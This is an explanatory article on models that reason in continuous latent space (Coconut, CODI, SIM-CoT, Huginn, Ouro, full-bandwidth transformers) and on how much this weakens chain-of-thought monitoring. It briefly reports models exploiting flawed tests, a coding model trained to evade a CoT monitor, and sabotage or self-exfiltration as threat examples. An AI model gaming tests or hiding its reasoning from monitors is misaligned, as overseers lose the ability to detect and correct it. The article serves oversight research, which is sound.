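# Measuring the oversight cost of letting models reason in continuous latent space

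## What is reasoning in continuous latent space, and why might it weaken oversight?

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, and most current models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps, called the chain of thought (CoT), make models more capable. They also allow CoT monitoring, in which a developer or a second model reads the CoT to look for a plan to cheat on a test, or for an instruction that a hostile web page slipped in.

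In continuous latent space reasoning, or latent reasoning, a model does some or all of its intermediate work in its internal vectors of numbers instead of in text. A vector can carry more information than a word, so the model may need fewer steps, but nobody can read a vector directly. People informally call such unreadable reasoning "neuralese". The subject reached a wider public in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model with a related technique (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

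### How a model writes out a sum

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) uses a school arithmetic problem small enough to follow all the way through. John writes 20 pages a day. How many days does he need to write three books of 400 pages each?

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer takes the vector from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier positions and outputs an updated vector, called the hidden state at that position and layer.

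At the top of the stack the model has to turn a vector back into a word. Write h for the last hidden state and W for the output layer, a table of learned weights. The product Wh gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(Wh)

The model draws one token from this distribution, or takes the most likely one. It adds the token to the text, looks up the token's embedding, and runs the whole stack again at the next position.

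On the problem about John's books, a model that Ferreira and colleagues trained to show its working writes 3\*400=1200, then 1200/20=60, then the answer, 60. When it starts the division, "1200" is already part of its input text, so every layer, including the first, can use it.

Sampling discards much of the information in the last hidden state. If that state favoured one continuation but gave serious weight to another, the emitted token records only the one chosen. Later positions can still read this position's hidden states from earlier layers, but not the last one, because each hidden state can be read only by layers above the one that produced it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in chess, therefore slightly overstates the loss when it describes everything in the hidden state except the chosen token as discarded at sampling.

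### Why hard problems push the work into text

The main theoretical argument for CoT monitoring depends on that restriction. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities, makes this argument for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models.

Inside a transformer, information moves up the layers and forward along the text, but never down the layers. Layer 31 at a later position can use a result that layer 30 computed at an earlier one, but layer 5 cannot. A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be. Results from the top layer can reach the lower layers only through the token the model emits. Reasoning that needs more dependent steps than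 the layers allow must therefore pass through the text at some point, with the text acting as the model's working memory.

A large model can probably do John's sum in one pass, so the difficulty is easier to see in small models. Ferreira and colleagues trained versions of a model with about one billion parameters on grade-school problems of this kind. The version that wrote out its steps got 61.9% right, compared with 25.5% for the version that answered immediately. Limited depth may not explain the whole gap, since worked solutions also give a model more to learn from in training.

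Even if the information must be somewhere in the text, people may not be able to read it, because a model could in principle give ordinary tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues answer that training on human writing leaves models with a strong habit of using words as people do. They combine the two claims into the "externalized reasoning property", which holds that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its CoT as working memory, and that by default humans can understand that CoT. If the worst behaviours, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself out of a company's servers, take long planning, then the planning should appear in the CoT. They think this is likely for many severe risks but treat it as an open question, and they warn that a CoT may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning.

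They also give a weaker reason for optimism, which is that models often think aloud even when the task doesn't require it. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flawed test. This habit can help monitoring, but it could disappear if training changes or if a model knows that someone is reading.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors shown only a model's CoT did much better than monitors shown only its actions (its tool calls and final answers).

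### The same sum without the words

The best-known latent design is Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. It differs from the procedure above only between the markers that open and close the latent phase. There, the model skips the output layer and the sampling step and uses the last hidden state h, called a continuous thought, directly as the input embedding at the next position. After the closing marker, the model emits tokens again. Hao and colleagues train the model to do this by replacing written reasoning steps with continuous thoughts a few at a time.

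Given John's problem, such a model reads the question, runs through a handful of continuous thoughts and writes that the answer is 60. A reader sees only that answer, just as if the model had answered at once. Yet the hidden steps do seem to help. The two latent models that Ferreira and colleagues tested on the grade-school problems scored 55.5% and 56.1%, much closer to the score of the model that shows its working than to that of the model that answers directly.

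Only half of Korbak and colleagues' argument holds for continuous thoughts. A model doing long serial reasoning must still feed output from the top of its layer stack back to the bottom, but it feeds back a vector instead of a word. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), a paper on detecting misaligned reasoning in such models, attributes both the efficiency of this method and the safety worry to the vectors having no inherent textual meaning. Looped transformers, the family to which GPT-6 Astra reportedly belongs, instead get extra computation by passing a token through the same layers several times before emitting the next one. They still produce words, but with a longer stretch of unreadable computation between them. The length of that stretch is the model's opaque serial depth.

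A monitor can still see the model's actions and final answer. Anyone with access to the model's internals can also train a probe, a small classifier that looks for a property in the hidden states, or apply the output layer to a continuous thought to see which words score highest.

We can't assume in advance how much oversight is lost when a model reasons in latent space. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, drafts a whole block of text and revises it over repeated passes, carrying both vectors and tokens from each pass to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found it about as monitorable as Gemma 4, the ordinary model it was adapted from, although DiffusionGemma does more of its computation in latent space. This result may not apply to other models. DiffusionGemma's design pulls the vectors towards the embeddings of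 likely words, and Engels and colleagues caution that other architectures, or heavy reinforcement learning, could make a latent space much more opaque.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions. A CoT is faithful if its text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

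Suppose the user adds a remark to John's problem saying they think the answer is 75. The model writes out the correct working, reaches 60, and then answers 75. The CoT is unfaithful as an account of why the model answered 75, because it never mentions the remark. A monitor can still notice that the answer contradicts the working and infer what happened. Conversely, a monitor may be unable to understand faithful reasoning. Guan and colleagues give the example of faithful reasoning in French and a monitor that knows no French.

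Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found something like the French case in real models. They asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to find security flaws in code, then removed from its hidden states a direction associated with identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is borderline evidence that the reasoning step in the text helped produce the answer. They then gave a jury of three language models the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer, and asked it to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have matched by grading every analysis "correct".

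Oversight depends on monitorability, which is whether a monitor can detect a given behaviour. Any comparison between written and latent reasoning must also rely on monitorability, because it can be tested in both kinds of model. Faithfulness can't be, since a continuous thought is part of the computation and does not describe it, which leaves no text to check.

### Written reasoning is an imperfect window too

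Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, suggest thinking of the chain of thought as a learned representation that happens to be in English. Training shapes it to help produce a rewarded output, but a monitor uses it for another purpose, so it can leave out details that matter only to the monitor. Even when those details are included, the text may be hard to follow, or the monitor may misjudge it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate scores for coverage, which is whether the text contains the needed reasoning, and legibility, which is whether a reader can follow it.

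The damage from training varies a lot. When Anwar and colleagues trained an open-weight OpenAI model to reason more briefly, its combined score for coverage and legibility on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They also trained a smaller coding model to pass the tests it could see while evading a CoT monitor. The monitor then caught 1.4% of that model's cheating, even though all of the model's reasoning was visible.

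In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report a finding that is harder to reconcile with the necessity argument. They gave models a hard medical-diagnosis task and kept only the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without a CoT, so the CoT could not be a story made up for an answer the model already had. They then measured how often the model got the diagnosis right with a given patient attribute present (a) and absent (b). The fraction (a − b)/a is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the attribute influenced. That share was at least 19% for the patient's sex and at least 24% for one clinical attribute, but the CoTs almost never mentioned either influence.

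Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need its CoT for the task but not for the property being monitored. For instance, it might need text to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass. They conjecture that monitoring becomes reliable once the property itself requires many consecutive steps. If so, the argument of Korbak and colleagues applies best to elaborate scheming and poorly to subtle bias. This also limits how much oversight latent reasoning can remove, because a monitor that reads only the CoT already misses influences that the CoT doesn't reveal.

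### Oversight cost

The sensible comparison is therefore with written reasoning as it is, omissions included. Oversight cost is the difference between two measurements:

oversight cost = M(explicit CoT) − M(latent reasoning)

Here M is a monitorability score. One common choice is AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random case with the property above a random case without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a monitor scored 0.90 on a model that writes its reasoning and 0.82 on its latent counterpart, the oversight cost would be 0.08. The definition allows the cost to be zero or negative. The figure means little unless one specifies the baseline model, the task, the target property, the monitor and what the monitor can access.

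The obvious baseline for a latent reasoning model is the same underlying model trained to write out its steps. A comparison with a model that answers immediately would show no loss of reasoning text, because neither model writes any. Another option is to compare models of similar ability. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning at length can nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly and is easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power overall. A latent model may look worse compared with a smaller model that reasons at length in text than with the same model trained to write out its steps.

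The property a monitor looks for depends on the task. It might be whether a hint swayed an answer, or whether a program cheats its tests, and a monitor may detect one but not the other in the same model. Ferreira and colleagues, who tested for reliance on a hint, found that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent.

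With a weak monitor, a switch to latent reasoning can appear not to reduce oversight, because the monitor was already getting little from the written reasoning. The jury in the security study by Li and colleagues was a weak monitor in this sense. Two people grading the same analyses agreed moderately with each other (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), while the jury's agreement with either person was about 0.15.

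Observers lose different amounts of oversight mainly because they have different access to the model. Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers of access: the internal computation, the raw CoT, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that an ordinary user sees. Latent reasoning removes the raw CoT, and with it the text a summary would be based on, but anyone who holds the model can still inspect its hidden states. On the same task, a developer who can train probes on those states might lose little oversight, while an outside auditor limited to text would see only the actions and the final answer.

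## How do models reason without writing words?

An ordinary transformer sends only the chosen token from its top layer back to its bottom layer. Latent designs send back more information. Coconut and its descendants send back a vector instead of a token. Looped transformers pass a vector through their layers several times before choosing a token, and the full-bandwidth transformer sends back both a vector and a token.

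### Coconut

The list of inputs shows most clearly how the design of Hao and colleagues works. Write e(x) for the embedding of token x, and h_t for the last hidden state at position t. If the marker that opens the latent phase stands at position i, the model receives these inputs from there on:

e(x_i), h_i, h_(i+1), h_(i+2), …

The first continuous thought is the state the model computes when it reads the opening marker. To get each later thought, the model runs all its layers on the previous thought, attending to the question and all earlier thoughts. Hao and colleagues tried ending the latent phase either with a small classifier that reads the thoughts or after a fixed number of thoughts. Both methods worked about equally well, and the team mostly used the fixed number.

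Training is harder, because nobody knows what a good thought looks like and so there is no target vector to copy. Hao and colleagues therefore remove the written steps in stages: at stage k, k × c continuous thoughts replace the first k steps, where c is the number of thoughts per step. With c = 2, the problem about John's three books goes through these versions:

- Stage 0: question, 3\*400=1200, 1200/20=60, answer
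- Stage 1: question, two thoughts, 1200/20=60, answer
- Stage 2: question, four thoughts, answer

For grade-school maths, they ran three such stages and then a final one that removed any remaining written working. Every solution became six thoughts and an answer, however long the written version had been.

The loss, which is the error that training is meant to reduce, counts only the remaining text. At stage 1, training therefore changes the two thoughts only in ways that help the model write the division and the answer, and doesn't push them to resemble "3\*400=1200". Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the model may find a better representation of the step than words. It is a drawback for a monitor, because the loss doesn't reward thoughts for staying close to language.

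The loss can shape the thoughts because gradients pass through them. Training starts from the error and works backwards through every operation that led to it, calculating how a slight change in each number would affect the error. Sampling a token blocks this route because a discrete choice can't change slightly. Continuous thoughts leave the route open, so training can use an error in John's answer to adjust the sixth thought, then the fifth, and so on back to the first.

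In practice, gradients alone were not enough. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained the model directly on six thoughts and an answer, it got 14.4% of the maths problems right, no better than the 16.5% of a model that answered immediately. With the stages, it reached 34.1%. Some of that gain came from the stages themselves, since a version that went through the same stages but had a learned "pause" token in place of each thought scored 24.1%.

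### Why a chain of thoughts is slow to train

Transformers normally train fast because the whole text is known in advance. The model can process every position in a thousand-token solution at once, because the input at position 500 comes from the training text and doesn't depend on the model's output at position 499.

Continuous thoughts remove this shortcut because each thought is the input for the next. Training with n thoughts requires n forward passes, one after another, and then one more to compute the loss on the remaining text. Storing the results for earlier positions avoids repeating work, but each pass must still wait for the one before. This is tolerable for six thoughts, which need seven passes, but it would be very slow for a model that reasons for thousands of steps, as models with an explicit CoT sometimes do.

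One way around the problem is to compute all the thoughts together. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes a model called LOTUS that sets aside a block of latent positions for each written step and refines all the blocks in parallel by looping the network over them. The number of sequential passes then depends on the number of loops, not the number of thoughts. Training also compares each block with the tokens of the step it stands for.

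### A vector in the wrong place

Another weakness of Coconut is that it feeds last hidden states into the model's first layer, which was pretrained only on token embeddings, a different kind of vector. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (Liu, Min and Cheng, 2026) argues that this mismatch makes training unstable, particularly in models that use separate tables for input embeddings and the output layer. In its tests, Coconut roughly matched explicit CoT on a model with 3 billion parameters but fell about 20 points behind on one with 8 billion.

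Their remedy is to mix the hidden state with a vector that does look like an embedding. The model computes its probabilities for the next token as usual. Instead of picking a token, it averages the embeddings of the likely ones, weighted by their probabilities, to get a vector e_pred. The next input is then

z = α h + (1 − α) e_pred

where h is a hidden state from a chosen layer and α lies between 0 and 1. Since e_pred is an average of real embeddings, z lies at most α times as far as h from the region that such averages can reach. Removing this mixture cost 8.0 points of accuracy on the 3-billion model and 23.5 on the 8-billion one, which fits the explanation. Some other methods, such as Soft Thinking, use e_pred alone.

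Liu and colleagues also alternate text and latent steps, inserting a latent step only where the model gives the next written token a low probability. A monitor would still be able to read much of the text, but not the steps where the model was least certain.

### CODI

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, argue that Coconut performs worse than explicit CoT largely because it is trained in stages. If the model forgets something at one stage, or never learns it properly, the error carries into the next. CODI trains in a single stage, using the same network as both teacher and student on every problem. The teacher is given the question and learns to write out the steps and the answer. The student is given the question, generates six continuous thoughts and learns to give the answer. A small two-layer network adjusts each thought before it goes back in as input.

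The total loss has three terms, with weights α, β and γ:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

The first two are ordinary next-token losses for the two roles. The third, the distillation loss, carries what the teacher has learned over to the student. Both roles lead up to the words "The answer is:", and at that colon the model is about to produce the answer. The distillation loss compares the hidden states at the colon, layer by layer:

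L_KD = average over layers of |h_teacher − h_student|

Training treats h_teacher as a constant in this term, so the student moves towards the teacher and the teacher doesn't move towards the student.

Shen and colleagues explain how matching the states at one token could teach a model to reason. They show that, to a good approximation, putting a written CoT before the colon adds a shift to the hidden state there, so the student can match the teacher if its six thoughts produce the same shift. Without the distillation term, they say, the thoughts help only marginally, because their only supervision comes from the final answer.

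They also delete the last written step from the training data. For John's problem, the data includes 3\*400=1200 but not 1200/20=60. If the division were there, the teacher could copy the 60, and its hidden state at the colon would contain the answer but little of the reasoning behind it.

CODI still generates its six thoughts one at a time during training, so the forward passes must run in sequence. Its loss also doesn't specify which thought should hold which step. The student could do all the reasoning in the third thought and use the others for something else without changing the loss.

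### SIM-CoT

This freedom can be harmful. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) increased the number of latent steps in Coconut. Accuracy generally rose from one step to four, but collapsed to 12.5% at five. In the failed model, the latent vectors had become nearly identical and had drifted away from the token embeddings. When decoded through the output layer, they gave mostly numbers and hardly any operators such as plus or minus, which a model needs for calculations with several steps.

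SIM-CoT gives each latent step its own written target. During training, a second network called the decoder, with the same architecture as the main model, receives the k-th latent vector z_k and has to write out the k-th step. Given z_1 for John's problem, it should produce 3\*400=1200, and given z_2 it should produce 1200/20=60. The decoder doesn't see the question, so z_k has to carry enough to reconstruct the step without it. The loss for this task adds up the decoder's errors over all tokens of all steps:

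L_step = − Σ_k Σ_t log p(y_k,t | z_k, y_k,<t)

Here y_k,t is the t-th token of step k, and y_k,<t are the tokens before it. The total loss is a weighted sum of L_step and the ordinary loss on the answer. Gradients from L_step flow back through the decoder and z_k into the main model, training it to form latent vectors that the decoder can use.

After training, the main model works without the decoder, so SIM-CoT takes no more compute to run than Coconut. Wei and colleagues designed SIM-CoT to be added to other methods. The version Ferreira and colleagues tested combines the decoder with CODI's three loss terms.

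The decoder is worth saving after training because it gives overseers a verbaliser that learned alongside the model, which Coconut and CODI don't provide. However, it has only learned to reproduce steps from written solutions, and the training doesn't prevent a latent vector from containing other information.

### Looped transformers

The designs above replace written steps along the text, whereas looped transformers add computation within each position. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. It has three parts. Two layers called the prelude turn the text into vectors e. A core block of four layers then updates a state s over and over, and two final layers, the coda, convert the last state into probabilities for the next token:

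e = prelude(text)
s_0 = random noise
s_i = core(e, s_(i−1)), for i = 1 to r
p(next token) = coda(s_r)

The core receives e again on every loop, so information about the text stays available as the state changes. Supplying e each time and starting from a random state make the loop more stable and more likely to settle on the same result wherever it starts.

The number of layers that a token passes through, the effective depth, is

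effective depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers

Huginn has four fixed layers and four looped ones, so its input passes through 8 layers with one loop and 132 (4 + 32 × 4) with 32 loops. Users can choose the number of loops when they run the model, without retraining it.

Huginn also learns without written solutions. Geiping and colleagues trained it from scratch to predict the next token in 800 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific writing. They drew the number of loops at random for each training sequence, usually a moderate number but occasionally a very large one, so that the model would work at many depths. To save memory, they passed gradients back through only the last eight loops. The prelude still learns from every example because its output feeds into those loops.

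Looping doesn't slow training the way continuous thoughts do. Each loop has to wait for the previous one, but every position in the text can go through a given loop at the same time, so the number of sequential steps grows with the number of loops, not with the length of the reasoning.

Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, loops its entire stack of layers. The smaller version has 24 layers and the larger one has 48. Each runs through all its layers up to four times, for an effective depth of up to 96 or 192. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops but cut the number to four because training became unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss. They suspect that gradients passing through many loops amplify small disturbances.

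Ouro can also learn how many loops a token needs. After each loop, a small gate outputs a probability λ of stopping there, and the chance of stopping at exactly loop t is

q(t) = λ_t × (1 − λ_1) × … × (1 − λ_(t−1))

The model stops once these chances add up to at least a chosen threshold. Suppose the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 on the first three loops. The chances of stopping are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, the model stops after the third loop, when the total reaches 0.8.

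During pretraining, the loss averages the next-token error after each loop, weighted by q(t), and subtracts a bonus for spreading q(t) evenly. The bonus keeps the model using all depths instead of mostly shallow ones. Zhu and colleagues later train only the gate, so that it continues when another loop would noticeably reduce the error. Because the loss includes the error after every loop, the state at the end of each loop has to predict the next token. That may keep these states closer to words than Coconut's thoughts are, although it doesn't constrain what the layers compute within each loop.

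Huginn and Ouro can still write an explicit CoT, since they emit ordinary tokens and read them back. In the standard version, the loops start afresh at each token, so a result from the last loop can reach the first loop of a later token only through the text. This protection depends on how the model caches the intermediate results that later tokens attend to. Geiping and colleagues also propose sharing one cache between loops to save memory, which lets the first loop at a new token read what the last loop computed at an earlier one. Unreadable computation can then build up over the whole text.

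### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, build that kind of accumulation into the design. Their model samples a token at every step, as usual, but the next input combines that token's embedding e_t with the last hidden state from the step before:

u_t = (W_H h_(t−1)) ⊙ σ(W_G e_t)

W_H and W_G are learned tables of weights, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each part gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation in a forward pass.

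Training this model exactly would be far slower than training Coconut, because the model would have to process a text of 8,192 tokens one token at a time. Wang and colleagues instead approximate the process with several passes over the whole text. The first pass is an ordinary one. The second shifts the resulting top-layer states one position to the right, combines them with the token embeddings and runs all positions through the model's layers again in parallel. A third pass does the same with the states from the second. With k passes, a hidden state can influence the inputs up to k − 1 tokens later.

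Three passes are enough in training, even though the model goes on to generate hundreds of tokens. In a run on 200 billion tokens, 75% of the batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, which increased compute by 28%. Without the three-pass batches, the feedback became unstable when it ran for longer than in training, but with them it stayed stable over 1,000 passes. Wang and colleagues say they don't know exactly why it settles so quickly. They also found that letting gradients flow from later passes into the hidden states of earlier ones improved performance.

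The model still produces text, but the text is no longer the only way for information to return to the first layer. Wang and colleagues point out that their design doesn't lengthen the total chain of computation, because an ordinary transformer also feeds a token back to the first layer at every step. The part of the chain that bypasses the text does get longer, and they acknowledge that this makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder. They suggest probes on the hidden states as a partial solution.

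Saved transcripts are also less useful. Running an ordinary model on its own past output recreates the hidden states it had at the time. That doesn't work for this model, because its hidden states also depended on feedback that the text doesn't record. Wang and colleagues could rebuild them approximately from the text with three parallel passes. The cached values were off by about 1.2%, and the model's top choice for the next token agreed 99.88% of the time. They checked only four maths solutions, averaging 420 tokens. If the result holds more widely, investigators could still examine the model's reasoning after an incident, but they would need its weights as well as the transcript.

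### Text diffusion

Engels and colleagues describe DiffusionGemma as a text diffusion model that starts with a block of random tokens, called the canvas, and revises every position in up to 48 passes, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. On each pass it keeps the tokens it is confident about and randomises the rest. It also carries forward a vector for each position, which is the average of all token embeddings weighted by their current probabilities, so a position can hold several candidate words at once. Unlike in an ordinary transformer, later words can influence earlier ones. When the canvas is finished, the model adds its tokens to the prompt as plain text and starts a new canvas with the vectors reset to zero. Other diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, carry only tokens from one pass to the next.

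### What differs for a monitor

Oversight of these designs depends on whether gradients flow through the reasoning states, as well as on whether any text remains. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, worry that such gradients reshape the states in ways that have no meaning a person could recognise. Reinforcement learning can also distort written reasoning, but they consider that less dangerous because the model mostly searches among texts like those it learned from.

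The other question is whether opaque state can accumulate from one token to the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that once the reasoning is unreadable, computation can return to the lower layers and start again without passing through readable text. Sheffield and colleagues add that emitting tokens alongside the vectors doesn't prevent this, because computation can still pass through the vectors.

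| Design | What returns as input | Does readable text remain? | Do gradients flow through the thoughts? | Can opaque state accumulate across tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | The chosen token | Yes | No | No |
| Coconut | Last hidden state | Only the answer, once training has removed all written steps | Yes | Yes, throughout the latent phase |
| CODI | Last hidden state, adjusted by a small network | Only the answer | Yes | Yes, over six thoughts |
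| SIM-CoT | Last hidden state | Only the answer, unless the developer keeps the decoder | Yes, including from the decoder | Yes, throughout the latent phase |
| Huginn | State of the core block, within one token | Yes | Yes, through the last eight loops | Only if loops share a cache |
| Ouro | Output of the whole stack, within one token | Yes | Yes, through up to four loops | Only if loops share a cache |
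| Full-bandwidth transformer | The chosen token and the last hidden state | Yes | Yes, across the training passes | Yes, over the whole output |
| Text diffusion | Draft tokens; in DiffusionGemma also a vector per position | Yes, as finished blocks | Not through tokens; for vectors, it depends on the training method | Within a block, if vectors return; not between blocks |

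## How much more can a hidden state carry than a word?

The designs above differ mainly in what passes from one reasoning step to the next. We can compare them using information theory, the mathematics of communication, by treating the link between two steps as a channel and counting how many different messages it could carry.

### Counting the bits

The basic quantity is entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. If outcome x has probability p(x), then

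H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and for N outcomes that maximum is log₂ N bits.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between its input and output over all input distributions. If the channel carries one of N symbols without error, its capacity is log₂ N bits per use.

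Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. One token can carry at most

log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits

If each number in the hidden state takes up 16 bits, the state has

2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits

That is about 1,900 times as many. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a paper on communication between AI agents, makes a similar comparison and suggests the extra room might hold things like the alternatives the model considered, their relative probabilities and which parts of the context matter.

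### Why 1,900 times the bits is not 1,900 times the ability

The figure of 32,768 counts memory, not usable messages. Two states that differ only in the last bit of one number are distinct in memory, but the layers that read them will almost always respond in the same way. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which compresses the output of software tools into vectors for AI agents, therefore uses a more careful formula:

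capacity = d_eff × log₂ B

where d_eff is the number of coordinates that carry independent information and B is the number of values a reader can tell apart in each. Suppose that 200 of the 2,048 coordinates were independent, with four distinguishable values each. The capacity would be 400 bits, or about 24 times that of a token. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the ratio can shrink.

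Tokens also carry less information than their maximum, which raises the ratio. Grammar and meaning rule out most continuations, so the model is usually almost certain of its next word. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) measured an average next-token entropy of about 0.26 bits in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, as it worked through problems. At that entropy, a token carries very little information, but sampling it also discards little about which other words the model might have produced. Anything else in the hidden state, such as a half-finished calculation, doesn't show up in these probabilities.

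*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about usable capacity. Chen, Leong and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small 2019 model, to solve grade-school maths problems with latent steps, using a decoder to reconstruct the written steps, much as SIM-CoT does. The best accuracy was 34.9% with one vector per written step and 39.1% with two, even though a step such as 3\*400=1200 is only a few tokens long and, by the nominal count, should fit easily in one vector. The second vector also gives the model an extra pass of computation, which may explain part of the gain. Even with one vector for every token, the latent model approached but didn't beat the 43.1% scored by the model that wrote its steps out.

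Chen and colleagues also trained a separate decoder to recover each written step from the finished models' latent states. The decoder's error sets a lower bound on the mutual information between state and step. The error grew from the first latent step to the sixth, so small deviations seem to accumulate when the model writes no tokens to bring the state back towards a definite value.

Later steps may also ignore much of what the state does carry. The chess model in *The Weight of Silence* is an extreme example. Replacing its continuous thoughts with the same fixed vector for every board, or with random noise of matching size, had no detectable effect on how often it played a legal move. Removing the thoughts did slight harm, and only vectors of exact zeros made performance collapse. The model still had the board in its prompt, and it apparently needed only ordinary-looking vectors in place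 of the thoughts, not information about the game.

Attention is another reason to distrust the ratio, because it already lets each layer read full-width vectors from lower layers at earlier positions. As Wang and colleagues point out, feeding the last hidden state back therefore widens only the path from the top layer to the bottom layer.

A continuous thought is computed deterministically from the question and the model's weights, so its entropy given both is zero and, strictly speaking, it contains no new information. It is useful because it gives the lower layers results they would otherwise have to recompute. Bits per step measure how much of those results could pass from one step to the next, but not how much useful work the model has done.

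The measured benefit is much smaller than the nominal increase in capacity. Wang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models, which feed back a whole hidden state along with each token, matched or approached ordinary models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. Models may also be able to get some of the benefit without passing vectors. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) argues that a model can achieve the efficiency gains associated with latent reasoning while passing only discrete tokens between steps.

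### Searching several paths at once

A wider channel should help most when the model can't yet determine which step is right, because a vector can blend several options (a superposition), while a written step normally commits to one.

Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut uses such blends to carry out a breadth-first search, which explores everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on. A depth-first search follows a single path to its end and backs up if it fails.

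Hao and colleagues' evidence comes from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they built from made-up categories, with statements of the form "Every X is a Y". To solve a puzzle, the model must find a chain of statements linking a named individual to one of two candidate categories. To see what the model was evaluating, they made it switch back to words after one or two continuous thoughts and recorded the probability it gave each category as the next step.

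In a puzzle about someone called Alex, four categories were possible first steps. After one thought, "lempus" had the highest probability, at 0.33. After two, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a path through "grimpus" rather than "lempus". A model that had committed to "lempus" after the first thought would not have reached "rorpus". Across the test set, the probabilities were well spread after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. Hao and colleagues suggest that delaying the choice helps because a category near the end of a path is easier to judge than one near its start.

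### A theorem, worked through on a small graph

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Ouro, turned this idea into a theorem about graph reachability. A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows. The model receives the arrows, a starting node and two candidate destinations. Exactly one destination can be reached from the start, and the model must identify it.

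Take a graph with seven nodes and six arrows:

A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F, G→D

Starting from A, is the reachable destination F or G?

Zhu and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer whose continuous thought after c steps is

t_c = (1 / √|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over every node v in V_c

V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, |V_c| is the number of nodes in it, and u_v is the embedding of node v. The square root keeps the length of the vector at 1. For this graph, the thoughts are:

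| Thoughts so far | Nodes in the blend | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 |

The model compares the last thought with the embeddings of the two candidates, F and G. The match is 0.41 with F and 0 with G, so it answers F.

The first layer copies the names of each arrow's start and end nodes into separate parts of the vector at that arrow's position. In the second layer, the current thought attends strongly to every arrow whose start node is in the blend, and adds the end nodes of those arrows. If the blend contains A, B and C, the arrows B→D and C→E both match, so the thought adds both D and E together. A final operation removes nodes with negligible weights and makes the remaining weights equal.

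A model that writes one node at a time must choose between B and C at the first step. If it chooses B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back. It can succeed in three steps only if it chooses correctly or works out the whole path in advance.

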